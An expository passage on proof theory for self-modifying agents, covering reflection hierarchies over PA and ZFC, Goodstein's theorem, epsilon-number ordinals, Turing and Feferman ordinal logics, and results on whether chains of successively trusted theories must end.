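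Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof uses ordinals, which continue counting past the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, $\omega^2$ and $\omega^\omega$. Every strictly falling sequence of ordinals is finite. Goodstein's idea was to replace the base with ω at every stage, as here for the sequence that starts from 3:

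| Base | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Written in that base | 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| With ω for the base | ω + 1 | ω | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. So the ordinals fall at every step, even while the numbers grow, and the sequence has to end.

Let G(m) be the statement that the Goodstein sequence starting from m reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, "G(m) for every m", and Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, gives an elementary proof of their result. Goodstein needed the ordinals that can be written with natural numbers, ω, addition, multiplication and powers, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the first ordinal beyond all of these. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen derived the consistency of PA, by very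 elementary reasoning, from the assumption that no simple program lists an endless falling sequence of ordinals below $\varepsilon_0$. Rathjen shows that PA can derive this assumption from Goodstein's theorem, so if PA proved the theorem, it would also prove its own consistency.

PA proves G(m) for each particular m, since the whole calculation, written out, is a proof. PA also proves that G(m) is provable in PA for every m, but this needs a different argument, because PA would need Goodstein's theorem to prove that every calculation ends. *Slow Reflection* (2016) points out the same difficulty for a closely related function. The argument instead uses another result of Gentzen's, that PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below $\varepsilon_0$. Induction up to α is the principle that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal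 below α. PA can formalise this result, as *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) notes. So PA can verify that, for every m, it proves enough induction to cover the ordinals in m's sequence, and therefore proves G(m).

One soundness schema then gives the general theorem:

$$\underbrace{\forall m\,\Box_{\text{PA}}\,G(\bar m)}_{\text{a theorem of PA}}\quad\text{and}\quad\underbrace{\forall m\,\bigl(\Box_{\text{PA}}\,G(\bar m)\rightarrow G(m)\bigr)}_{\text{an axiom of }T_1}\quad\text{give}\quad\forall m\,G(m)$$

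Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this example in their 2013 paper and marked the claim as unchecked, but it is correct. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) records a sharper result about a wider family of Goodstein sequences, in which the base may grow by other simple rules. Over PA, the statement that all of these sequences reach 0 is equivalent to saying that PA never proves a false claim of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". This is only a small part of PA's soundness schema, so level 1 has more than it needs to prove that they all do.

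Suppose an agent is deciding whether to build a machine that runs a Goodstein sequence to the end before doing any useful work. At level 1 the agent can prove that the machine will finish for every starting number, while at level 0 it can prove this only for numbers it knows in advance. These proofs need not be as long as the calculations, since *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) constructs short proofs in PA for the values of a function that grows about as fast. But a parent approving a successor usually doesn't know which inputs the successor will receive, so it needs the general statement.

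### One epsilon number per level

Gentzen's work also provides a way to measure whole theories. *Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2021) defines the proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory T using the orderings of numbers that a simple program can compute and that T proves to have no infinite descending sequence. The proof-theoretic ordinal is the smallest ordinal that none of these orderings exceeds in length. For PA this is $\varepsilon_0$, because PA can prove that there is no infinite descending sequence for some such ordering of each smaller length, but not for any of length $\varepsilon_0$.

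A program can describe the same ordinal in many ways, and Georg Kreisel showed that with a sufficiently contrived description, induction along ω is enough to prove any reasonable theory consistent. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) explains that, for this reason, we can't measure the strength of T by the least ordinal up to which we need induction to prove T consistent.

The ordinal $\varepsilon_0$ is the limit of the towers $\omega$, $\omega^\omega$, $\omega^{\omega^\omega}$ and so on, and the first solution of the equation $\omega^\beta=\beta$. The next solution, $\varepsilon_1$, is the limit of the same kind of tower built on top of $\varepsilon_0+1$. The solutions continue with $\varepsilon_2$, $\varepsilon_3$ and so on, and are called the epsilon numbers.

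PA proves induction up to each tower, but not up to $\varepsilon_0$. Gentzen's method derives induction up to $\omega^\alpha$ for one formula from induction up to α for a more complicated formula. Repeating this reaches every tower, but a single proof contains only finitely many repetitions, so no one proof covers all the towers. PA does prove that, for each tower, there is a PA proof of induction up to it. As with Goodstein's theorem, the soundness schema for PA turns this into induction along all the towers at once, which is induction up to $\varepsilon_0$. By applying Gentzen's method again from there, $T_1$ proves induction up to every ordinal below $\varepsilon_1$.

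Frittaion (2022), in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic*, credits the exact result to Kreisel and Azriel Lévy. Adding PA's soundness schema to PA gives the same theorems as adding induction up to $\varepsilon_0$ for every formula. Each further round extends the induction to the next epsilon number:

| Level over PA | Same theorems as | Proof-theoretic ordinal |
|---|---|---|
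| 7 | PA with induction up to $\varepsilon_6$ | $\varepsilon_7$ |
| 6 | PA with induction up to $\varepsilon_5$ | $\varepsilon_6$ |
| 2 | PA with induction up to $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_2$ |
| 1 | PA with induction up to $\varepsilon_0$ | $\varepsilon_1$ |
| 0 | PA | $\varepsilon_0$ |

An agent that starts at level 7 therefore falls from $\varepsilon_7$ to $\varepsilon_0$, one epsilon number for each self-modification.

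*Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a matching formula, in which α rounds of a soundness schema give the ordinal $\varepsilon_\alpha$. Its base theory is not PA but ACA₀, a theory about numbers and sets of numbers that proves exactly the same statements about numbers as PA. Its schema covers only formulas that begin "for every set X" and otherwise quantify over numbers. But the paper also shows that rounds of this schema match rounds of the full schema over PA when PA's language has one extra variable for a set. PA needs such a variable to express "no endless falling sequence" in a single formula, so the $\varepsilon_\alpha$ result applies to the stack.

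Earlier results by Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev stay within the language of arithmetic and depend on choosing a natural notation for the ordinals. In the version of Schmerl's theorem that Pakhomov and Walsh use, level n over PA proves the same statements of any fixed complexity as $\varepsilon_n$ rounds of a restricted schema over a much weaker arithmetic. This measures the levels differently but gives the same number. Beklemishev calculated ordinals for fragments of PA, all of which are below the bottom of this stack.

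### What the ordinal does not count

A self-modification that lowers the ordinal of an agent's theory from $\varepsilon_7$ to $\varepsilon_6$ loses less mathematics than the infinitely many ordinals between them might suggest. The agent keeps the whole base theory, and it can pass on theorems about numbers as extra axioms without changing its successor's ordinal. Walsh notes that a theory's ordinal stays the same when one adds true statements from a class that includes all true statements of arithmetic. For example, an agent at level 1 can pass on Goodstein's theorem. Its successor can then prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, although the successor's ordinal is still $\varepsilon_0$, the same as that of plain PA.

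Theories with the same ordinal can also prove different theorems. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) gives the standard example: PA and PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" both have the ordinal $\varepsilon_0$, although PA doesn't prove the axiom. So a fall from $\varepsilon_7$ to $\varepsilon_6$ is best read as a loss of general methods, since the successor has fewer forms of induction to apply to new questions.

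### Proofs that become too long to find

An agent with limited time can also lose theorems that its theory still proves. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that a stronger theory can give much shorter proofs of theorems that a weaker theory also proves. For neighbouring levels of the stack, no computable function limits how much longer the weaker theory's proofs can be. To see why, let A be the statement that $T_6$ is consistent, which $T_7$ proves and $T_6$ does not.

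1. For any sentence φ, $T_7$ has a proof of "A or φ" that is only a little longer than φ itself. It proves A and adds φ at the end.
2. Suppose a computable function f limited the loss, so that whenever $T_6$ proves a theorem with a $T_7$ proof of length L, it has a proof no longer than f(L).
3. A program could then decide whether $T_6$ proves "A or φ" by trying every possible proof up to that length.
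4. But $T_6$ proves "A or φ" exactly when $T_6$ with the axiom "not A" proves φ. The program would therefore decide what follows from a consistent theory that contains arithmetic, and no program can do that.

Passing A on to the successor removes this set of examples, but the problem remains. $T_7$ also proves that $T_6$ with A added is consistent. The successor can't prove that, so the same argument works with this consistency statement in place of A.

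More natural examples come from limits on proof length. Let C(n) be the statement that $T_6$ plus the axiom "$T_6$ is consistent" has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. $T_7$ proves that this theory is consistent, so it can prove C(n) by substituting n into that general result. For n equal to one million, the proof needs 20 binary digits to write n and a fixed amount of argument. $T_6$ can prove C(n) by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the length of that proof grows exponentially with n. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), Pavel Pudlák conjectured that a theory has no proofs of such statements whose length grows only polynomially with n.

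These are still statements about proofs, but Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, found the effect in combinatorics, though for fragments of PA and not for levels above it. The Paris–Harrington principle is a variant of Ramsey's theorem about unavoidable patterns in large finite sets. Even very weak arithmetic can prove each instance of it, by searching until a large enough set turns up. A fragment of PA with enough induction can prove the instances by natural mathematical arguments, but in a fragment with slightly less induction, some of them have only proofs that Freund calls "ridiculously long".

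Designers can recover some short proofs without using any levels by starting the agent's stack from ACA₀, which makes those proofs available at level 0. ACA₀ proves the same theorems about numbers as PA, but its proofs can be hyperexponentially shorter, as *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) notes. The difference can grow like a tower of exponents whose height increases.

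### When the base theory is ZFC

The sequence of epsilon numbers applies to PA but not to ZFC. Frittaion states the rule for theories that consist of finitely many axioms plus induction for every formula. PA can be written that way but ZFC cannot. ZFC also proves induction up to $\varepsilon_0$, and up to far larger ordinals, for every formula in its language, so if its soundness schema amounted to no more than this, ZFC would prove itself sound.

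ZFC also has a proof-theoretic ordinal if its theorems about orderings are true, but nobody has described it as explicitly as PA's. Nobody has done this even for second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is much weaker than ZFC. Walsh wrote in 2021 that second-order arithmetic still had no ordinal analysis. *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (2024) gives one but calls it "qualitative", because it proves that suitable ordinals exist without calculating them. Toshiyasu Arai has announced another analysis.

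One can still show that each self-modification over ZFC lowers the ordinal. The theory $T_1$ over ZFC has ZFC's soundness schema, so it proves, as a single statement, that every ordering ZFC proves to have no infinite descending sequence does in fact have none. These orderings can be joined end to end, one for each such proof in ZFC. An infinite descending sequence in the combined ordering would eventually stay inside one of the pieces, so $T_1$ can prove that there is none. The combined ordering is at least as long as ZFC's ordinal, and adding one element at the end makes it longer. The ordinal of $T_1$ is therefore larger than that of ZFC, and the same argument works at every level. The argument does not show how large the steps are.

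For an agent that cares about arithmetic, the base theory matters much more than the level. ZFC proves that every finite level over PA is sound, so even an agent at level 0 over ZFC can prove everything that an agent at level 10^100 over PA could, and it can still prove Goodstein's theorem. Similarly, if the designers add Fallenstein and Soares's inaccessible cardinal to the base theory, an agent at level 0 can prove every statement about numbers that any finite level over ZFC proves.

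This is good evidence that a large budget is enough. If the designers can say in advance what mathematics a task needs, they can put it in the base theory, and the agent will never lose it. I know of no case in the literature where an agent gets a practical decision wrong because it is one level too low. Among the known examples of lost mathematics, Goodstein's theorem is about as close as any to everyday mathematics.

 

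The opposing evidence concerns mathematics that nobody can specify beforehand. An agent can't pass down a general statement that it hasn't yet proved, and designers can't calculate a safe margin for the longer proofs, because no computable function bounds their length. For an agent doing open-ended research, the loss is therefore real, but its practical size is unknown. Starting at a higher level postpones the loss without reducing it at any single step.

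## What changes if the agent starts at an infinite ordinal

Designers who choose a finite level must name a number before the agent has learned anything. They can leave that choice to the agent, because infinite ordinals such as ω and ω + 1 can serve as levels too. The theory at level α has the soundness schema of every theory below it:

$$T_\alpha\;=\;T_0\;+\;\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{T_\beta}\,\varphi(\bar k)\rightarrow\varphi(k)\bigr)\quad\text{for every }\beta<\alpha\text{ and every formula }\varphi(k)$$

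At finite levels this gives the same theories as before. $T_\omega$ is the union of all the finite levels, and $T_{\omega+1}$ adds the soundness schema of $T_\omega$.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives the rule that an agent at level α can build one at level β exactly when β is lower than α. When β is lower, the argument for levels 7 and 6 carries over because the axioms of $T_\alpha$ include the schema for $T_\beta$. If β equals α, Löb's theorem prevents the parent from approving the successor, and if β is higher, the successor's theory contains the parent's.

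### Finite chains that nobody can bound in advance

Suppose an agent starts at level ω + 3 and always drops as little as it can. Three self-modifications take it down to ω. No level lies directly below ω, so the next successor must have a finite level, and the agent has to name one. If it names one million, that handover is the fourth self-modification, and another million lead down to level 0:

$$3+1+1{,}000{,}000=1{,}000{,}004$$

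If the agent names a billion instead, the chain has 1,000,000,004 self-modifications. The agent can exceed any limit the designers guess beforehand when it leaves ω.

Every chain still ends, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Suppose one did. Any nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so there is a smallest ordinal that starts an infinite decreasing sequence. But the next ordinal in that sequence is smaller and also starts one, which is a contradiction.

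Higher starting levels give the agent more choices. From ω·2, the agent must choose a number n and drop to level ω + n. After n more self-modifications it reaches ω, where it chooses a second number. From ω², it first drops to a level such as ω·3, where the coefficient 3 is how many more times it will get to choose a number.

| Start | What the agent chooses | Self-modifications |
|---|---|---|
| ω + 3 | One million on leaving ω | 3 + 1 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,004 |
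| ω·2 | One thousand on leaving ω·2, then one million on leaving ω | 1 + 1,000 + 1 + 1,000,000 = 1,001,002 |
| ω² | Three later choices, then ten each time | 1 + 3 × (1 + 10) = 34 |

The last chain is the shortest, although it starts from the highest level. A higher ordinal lets the agent make more decisions about its budget, but the agent can still choose small numbers.

### What a later choice is worth

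An agent that starts at an infinite ordinal can wait until it knows more before fixing how many times it will modify itself. An agent at ω + 3 can improve itself three times and let the third successor choose the number of further rewrites, since that successor may understand far better how many its task will take. An agent at ω·2 can also choose how many improvements to make before that final choice. But an agent at ω must choose a finite level for its successor, and from then on the levels count down as in a finite stack.

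The extra knowledge is of little use, because designers who are unsure whether the agent needs a thousand levels or a billion can give it 10^100. If an agent never has room for more than 1,000 binary digits when it names a level, the number it names on leaving ω is below $2^{1000}$, and an agent that started at level $2^{1000}$ could have made just as many self-modifications. So an infinite level allows longer chains only if the agent's capacity to write down numbers grows beyond what its designers planned for.

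Starting at an infinite ordinal also leaves the choice of starting level arbitrary. A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* described PA(ω), the theory at level ω over PA, as trustworthy but not "particularly canonical", since one could equally well take PA(ω) with its own consistency added. Wei Dai's self-recognising programs used theories from the finite stack. He agreed that moving through those theories perhaps gave only an illusion of self-improvement, because the programs could never go beyond PA(ω).

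An infinite level makes matters worse for the agent that is supposed to press a button but doesn't mind delay, because the designers can't state in advance any limit on how many times it may put off the task.

### Two theories at level ω

The 2013 paper defines its theory at level ω differently. Logicians usually take the union of the finite levels, as above. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead put the soundness of all the finite levels into one quantified statement for each formula. Call their theory $T^*$:

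$$T^*\;=\;T_0\;+\;\forall n\,\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{T_n}\,\varphi(\bar k)\rightarrow\varphi(k)\bigr)\quad\text{for every formula }\varphi(k)$$

The union has a separate axiom for each n, while $T^*$ has one axiom that covers every n. This makes $T^*$ stronger, because it proves the union sound:

1. A proof in the union $T_\omega$ is a finite list, so it uses only finitely many axioms, and some finite level $T_n$ contains them all. PA can verify this.
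2. So if $T_\omega$ proves φ(k), then some $T_n$ proves φ(k).
3. By the axiom of $T^*$, φ(k) is then true.

$T^*$ therefore proves every instance of the soundness schema for $T_\omega$. Conversely, $T_{\omega+1}$ proves the axioms of $T^*$, because it proves the soundness schema for $T_\omega$, which contains every finite level. So $T^*$ has the same theorems as $T_{\omega+1}$, which is one level higher than its label indicates.

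That step allows one more self-modification. An agent that reasons in the union can go straight to level one million and make 1,000,001 self-modifications in all. An agent that reasons in $T^*$ can first hand over to one that reasons in the union, which brings the total to 1,000,002. A chain from the paper's level ω + 3 can have 1,000,005 self-modifications if it passes through the union.

The two theories also differ in which successors an agent can approve. Suppose the successor will toss a coin until it lands heads, count the tosses, and then reason at the level with that number. An agent that reasons in $T_\omega$ can approve a successor at any particular finite level, but it can't approve this one, because it would have to trust every finite level at once, which amounts to trusting $T_\omega$. An agent that reasons in $T^*$ can approve it.

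Fallenstein's first version of the trick with the constant K depends on the same distinction. According to the 2012 post, PA at level ω can formalise the argument that the programs accepted by the K method are safe for any number of steps. With an unlimited search, that argument uses the soundness of every finite level in a single statement, so it works in $T^*$ but not in the union.

### How a program writes down an infinite level

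An agent's proof checker must recognise the axioms of $T_\alpha$, so it needs a name for each level below α and a way to tell which of two names stands for the lower level. An ordinal notation provides names for the ordinals, which are natural numbers or short expressions that a program can code as numbers, and a program that compares the names.

A pair of numbers can represent any level below ω². For example, (3, 10) stands for ω·3 + 10. To compare two levels, the program compares the first numbers and, if they are equal, the second numbers. An agent at level ω² needs one extra symbol that ranks above all the pairs, so a small infinite level takes hardly more storage than a finite one.

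Only ordinals that have such a notation, which logicians call computable ordinals, can serve as levels. Uncountably many ordinals are the length of some ordering of the natural numbers, but there are only countably many programs, so most of these ordinals have no notation.

No program can tell in general which notations are genuine. Turing explained why in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). If a program could recognise every genuine notation, another program could list them all and join their orderings end to end. The result would be a genuine notation for an ordinal larger than any on the list, so the list would have left it out. Designers therefore can't give an agent a universal test for notations and let it use any notation that passes.

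The choice of notation matters from level ω onwards. Walsh explains, for stacks that add only consistency statements, that the usual definition doesn't determine the theory at level ω + 1. The new axiom at that level is about the theory at level ω, and writing it in arithmetic requires choosing a program that lists that theory's axioms. Two programs can list the same axioms without PA being able to prove that they do, so soundness statements that use different programs to define the theory can have different consequences. Turing had already noted that a theory at a limit level depends on the rule that describes the sequence below it as well as on the sequence itself.

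### How Turing could prove any truth of a simple form

Turing wanted to know whether continuing the stack through the infinite ordinals could overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines his "ordinal logic" as any uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each notation for an ordinal. Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", some notation for ω + 1 gives a theory that proves it.

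Fermat's last theorem has this form, and in 1939 nobody had proved it. The proof of Turing's theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* applies to it as follows. A program names a sequence of levels, and L is the name for the limit of that sequence. On input n, the program checks the first n cases of Fermat's last theorem. If they all hold, it outputs the name for level n. If it finds a counterexample, it outputs L + 1, the name for the level directly above L. A standard technique for self-reference lets the program refer to its own limit.

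1. If Fermat's last theorem is true, the program names 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. L is then a genuine notation for ω, and L + 1 is a genuine notation for ω + 1.
2. If the theorem were false, the program would eventually name L + 1. The theory $T_L$ would then contain $T_{L+1}$, which proves that $T_L$ is consistent. So $T_L$ would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out the second step, so PA proves "if $T_L$ is consistent, then Fermat's last theorem is true".
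4. $T_{L+1}$ proves that $T_L$ is consistent, so it proves Fermat's last theorem.

This proof does not rely on the infinitely many levels below ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an odd description of the base theory works just as well. The description lists the axioms of PA and adds 0 = 1 if a counterexample to the theorem is ever found. If the theorem is true, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA, but the consistency of the theory described this way implies the theorem. Turing had to go as far as ω + 1 only because his notations do not allow such tricks at the finite levels.

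No single notation can do this for every true statement of this form. As Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger note in the paper discussed below, such a notation would give a consistent theory that proves every such truth and whose axioms a program can list, and no such theory exists. Turing proved more generally that, with almost any reasonable notation, a stack can't be complete if its theorems depend only on the ordinal.

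### Feferman's theorem and its exact bounds

Turing conjectured that the method would reach every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this for the kind of soundness schema Turing used, which adds the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ, with no free variables. The axiom adds nothing if T proves φ, and otherwise it follows from the true statement that no number codes a proof of φ in T. All the levels together therefore prove only what the base theory proves with the help of true statements of Turing's simple form.

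The schema with a variable, the one that agents in the stack use, has no such limit. In 1962 Feferman proved that for every true statement of arithmetic, some notation gives a theory over PA that proves it, and that the level can always be below

$$\omega^{\omega^{\omega+1}}.$$

The variable lets the theory pass from "T proves φ of each number" to "φ holds of every number". Over PA, the schema is equivalent to this principle, as Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* and as Feferman proved.

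Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found that how high the levels must go to prove a true statement depends on how many times the statement alternates between "for every number" and "there is a number". Goodstein's theorem alternates once: it says that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches 0. If a true statement begins with "for every" and has at most 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, it can be proved using levels arranged along some computable ordering of length $\omega^n+1$. The length is $\omega+1$ for three blocks and $\omega^2+1$ for five. Orderings of length $\omega^n$ or less are too short even for some true statements with 2n blocks.

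These bounds allow any computable ordering that PA proves is linear. Feferman used a stricter kind of notation, which builds each ordinal from smaller ones by successors and limits. For that kind, Pakhomov and colleagues lower his bound to $\omega^\omega$ and show that no smaller bound works.

Designers must already know a truth of arithmetic to pick a notation that lets an agent starting below $\omega^\omega$ prove it. For a statement φ, the construction in the 2024 paper produces a computable ordering that has length $\omega^n$ if φ is true. If φ is false, the ordering continues with further copies of $\omega^n$, arranged as densely as the fractions, and contains an infinite descending sequence. PA can prove φ from induction along this ordering, and a theory one level above the ordering has that induction principle. So anyone who knows that the ordering is a genuine notation can infer φ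 from that alone.

Turing said of his own theorem that it "as usual is of no value". One could use it to prove Fermat's last theorem, but only by accepting a certain formula as an ordinal notation, which already assumes that Fermat's last theorem is true. He regarded accepting the formula as a step of intuition, and the rest of the work as mechanical.

The theorems also make the level unreliable as a measure of strength. If a contrived notation for ω + 1 lets an agent settle Fermat's last theorem, then one can infer little about what an agent can prove from the fact that it starts at ω + 1. With natural notations, such as the pairs for levels below ω², the level does measure strength, and over PA it corresponds to an epsilon number. But, as Walsh explains, nobody has a precise definition of a natural notation.

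### What the agent proves and what the observer believes

An agent at level α approves a successor at level β as it would at finite levels, by reading the successor's code and using the soundness schema for $T_\beta$. It must also prove that β is lower than α, which takes a short calculation with the names of the two ordinals.

The agent doesn't need to prove that its notation is genuine, meaning that it contains no infinite descending sequence. Pakhomov and Walsh leave this condition out of their formal definition of a notation, partly because many theories that work with notations can't prove, or even express, that every descending sequence ends. Their definition requires a formula that picks out the names, a formula that compares them, a proof in weak arithmetic that the ordering is linear, and a number that marks a position in the ordering.

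An agent with a bad notation would therefore approve successors by the same steps. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first level that a sequence names is the one directly above the sequence's own limit. The limit theory then contains a theory that proves the limit theory consistent, so both are inconsistent. An agent reasoning in either theory could prove that every action is fine.

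The agent's proof that its chain will end does not guarantee that it will. Pakhomov and colleagues show that the theory at a given level proves induction along every lower part of the ordering, so the agent can prove that the levels below its successor contain no infinite descending sequence definable in arithmetic. But the result holds for every computable ordering that PA proves to be linear, including those that do contain such a sequence. An agent with a bad notation can therefore give the same proof, and its conclusion may be false.

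The outside observer has to supply the missing belief. If the base theory is sound and the notation is genuine, then every level is sound. The proof extends the induction used for the finite levels along the ordinals, and it requires a theory stronger than the levels it covers. The observer can also conclude that every chain of self-modifications ends, because each one lowers the level.

Designers need to assume very little to start an agent at a low infinite level over PA. PA proves induction along the pairs that represent ordinals below ω², and ZFC proves that the corresponding levels are sound, so designers who accept ordinary mathematics can start an agent at ω² as safely as at level 7. Much higher levels need more complicated notations, and showing that such a notation really denotes an ordinal may require strong assumptions.

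Halbach describes an "overthinking objection" to the idea that accepting a theory commits a person to its soundness, and then to the soundness of each theory that follows. If that idea is right, a person who accepts a reasonable-looking theory may be committed to a contradiction at a higher level, and checking the first theory for consistency is not enough to rule this out. The objection applies to designers who extend the stack along a notation they haven't checked, but not to designers with a sound base theory and a genuine notation, because every level of their stack is sound.

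## Whether every chain of sound theories must end

Every chain inside the stack ends, because each self-modification lowers the agent's level and ordinals cannot decrease forever. But designers could use any program that lists theories, and this argument doesn't establish whether some other endless sequence of sound theories exists in which each trusts the next. Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence is endless and sound, but each of its theories proves only that the next one is consistent. Whether a chain must end therefore depends on how much each theory must prove about the next.

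### Degrees of trust

Suppose a power station keeps a log, and a program can check any entry in it. Claims about the whole future of the station differ in how many times they switch between "for every" and "there is":

| Degree of trust | A theorem that it guarantees | How the theorem begins |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | "The reactor never overheats" | For every day |
| 1-consistency | "Someone eventually answers every alarm" | For every alarm there is a day |
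| 2-consistency | "Every pump eventually stops failing for good" | For every pump there is a day such that on every later day |

A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence that begins with "for every number" and has at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* that this is equivalent to a limited form of soundness: every theorem of the theory that begins with "for every number" and has at most n + 1 blocks is true.

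The alarm example shows why the count goes up by one. Suppose a 1-consistent theory proves that someone answers alarm 12, but nobody ever does. Then "nobody answers alarm 12 on any day" is a true sentence with one block, and the theory contradicts it, which a 1-consistent theory can't do. So if the theory proves that someone answers alarm 12, someone does, and the same holds for any other alarm. If the theory proves that every alarm is answered, it also proves this for each alarm separately, so every alarm is in fact answered.

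For each n, a single sentence of arithmetic can express that a given theory is n-consistent. The theory's soundness schema implies all these sentences, so any theory that proves every instance of the schema also proves, for each n, that the given theory is n-consistent.

### The theorem against endless descent

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program lists an endless sequence of theories $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$ in which $W_0$ is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. The theories need to contain only a weak fragment of PA, so the theorem covers any line of agents that keeps ordinary arithmetic. The theorem assumes 2-consistency only for $W_0$ because the 2-consistency of the later theories follows. "$W_1$ is 2-consistent" is a sentence with three quantifier blocks, and any such sentence is true if a 2-consistent theory proves it.

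To prove this for theories that contain PA, let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent".

1. Assume D, and take such a program. Delete $W_0$ from its list. In the remaining sequence, each theory still proves the next one 2-consistent. Call this fact F.
2. F has two blocks, since it says that for every index there is a proof. F is true and $W_0$ is 2-consistent, so $W_0$ with F as an extra axiom is consistent.
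3. $W_0$ also proves that $W_1$ is 2-consistent. Together with F, this says that the shortened list begins with a 2-consistent theory and that each theory on it proves the next one 2-consistent. So $W_0$ with F proves D.
4. $W_0$ contains PA. Everything that PA with D proves is therefore a theorem of $W_0$ with F, which is consistent, so PA with D is consistent too.
5. The argument so far has used only PA and D. PA with D therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. So PA refutes D, and D is false.

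The simplest endless sequence, in which each theory is PA with the soundness schema of the next, collapsed because its definition treats every index the same way. The argument here doesn't depend on a particular definition, because D refers only to some program, without specifying which, and removing the first entry from a list still leaves a list.

Only the second step needs 2-consistency. A 1-consistent theory need only be compatible with true sentences that have one block of quantifiers, and F has two, so the theory might refute F. But if PA proves F, then $W_0$ does too, and the argument works even for plain consistency. This gives an older theorem, which Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found independently. For a computable sequence of consistent theories, PA cannot prove the single statement that each theory proves the next one consistent. They also showed that endless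 computable sequences of sound theories exist if a single proof is not required. This answered a question of Haim Gaifman's, decades before Christiano and Fallenstein's workshop.

A line of successor agents must therefore end, however its theories are defined, if the theories are sound, a program can compute the line, and each agent fully trusts the next. Herreshoff's endless sequence has the full soundness schema at every step, but its theories prove false statements. Albert Visser had already constructed such a sequence in 1988, and Łełyk and Walsh note that its theories are not even 1-consistent.

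The theorem does not limit the length of a chain, but a related result does. It concerns ACA₀, the counterpart of PA that also covers sets of numbers, and the soundness schema for formulas that begin "for every set X". Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no endless sequence of theories, all sound for these formulas, in which each theory proves the schema for the next. This includes sequences that no program can list. Each such theory therefore has a rank, an ordinal that measures how far a chain can descend from it. Seven rounds of the schema over ACA₀ give a theory of rank 7.

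So an agent that starts at level 7 of that stack can't gain an eighth self-modification by choosing successors from outside the stack, provided that these successors keep ACA₀ and are sound for the formulas in question. The agent's starting theory determines the maximum number of self-modifications.

### Endless sequences with 1-consistency

If each theory only has to prove that the next is 1-consistent, the sequence can go on forever. Pakhomov and Walsh construct an example from a fragment of PA with limited induction. Each theory $W_n$ in the sequence adds one sentence to a weak arithmetic. Roughly, the sentence states that some number p codes a proof, in the fragment, of a false statement of the form "some number passes this test", and that p − n rounds of a soundness schema for sentences with two quantifier blocks yield a theory that is still sound for such sentences.

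The fragment is sound, so no such p exists. $W_n$ can't prove this in general, but it can verify that no number up to n is p. It can therefore prove that p − n is at least 1, remove one round, and conclude that $W_{n+1}$ is 1-consistent. Each theory in effect describes itself as part of a finite stack taller than any number it has checked.

These theories are 1-consistent but not sound, because they all include the false axiom that p exists. The construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids this axiom. For 1-consistency over PA, let S be a theory which implies that if one starts from PA and repeatedly adds the 1-consistency of the theory so far, the result is still 1-consistent after any finite number of steps. The axioms of $W_n$ are listed by a program that prints the axioms of PA. Meanwhile, the program goes through the proofs in S with code numbers up to n and picks out those that conclude "some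 number passes this test". For each one, it searches for a number that passes. When it has found them all, it prints one more axiom, "$W_{n+1}$ is 1-consistent".

Since S is sound, every search succeeds and every $W_n$ gets its extra axiom. If S did prove a false statement of this kind, the search would run forever at some index N. $W_N$ would then be plain PA, and the earlier theories would form a finite stack above it. As in Christiano and Fallenstein's proof, $W_0$ is 1-consistent in both cases. The extra axioms are therefore all true, so every theory in this endless chain is sound.

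The step from 1-consistency to 2-consistency is therefore where an endless computable sequence of sound theories becomes impossible:

| What each theory proves about the next | Can a computable sequence of sound theories be endless? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | No |
| Its full soundness schema | No |

All the known endless sequences are artificial. According to Walsh, their inventors used self-reference and other logical tricks, while natural theories, those that arise in mathematical practice, seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength, which would rule out an endless descent through them. Nobody can prove this without a definition of "natural", and Walsh calls this a major open problem in mathematical logic. An agent that chose its successors' theories only from those that mathematicians already use would probably run out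 of theories even if it required only consistency.

### From theories to agents

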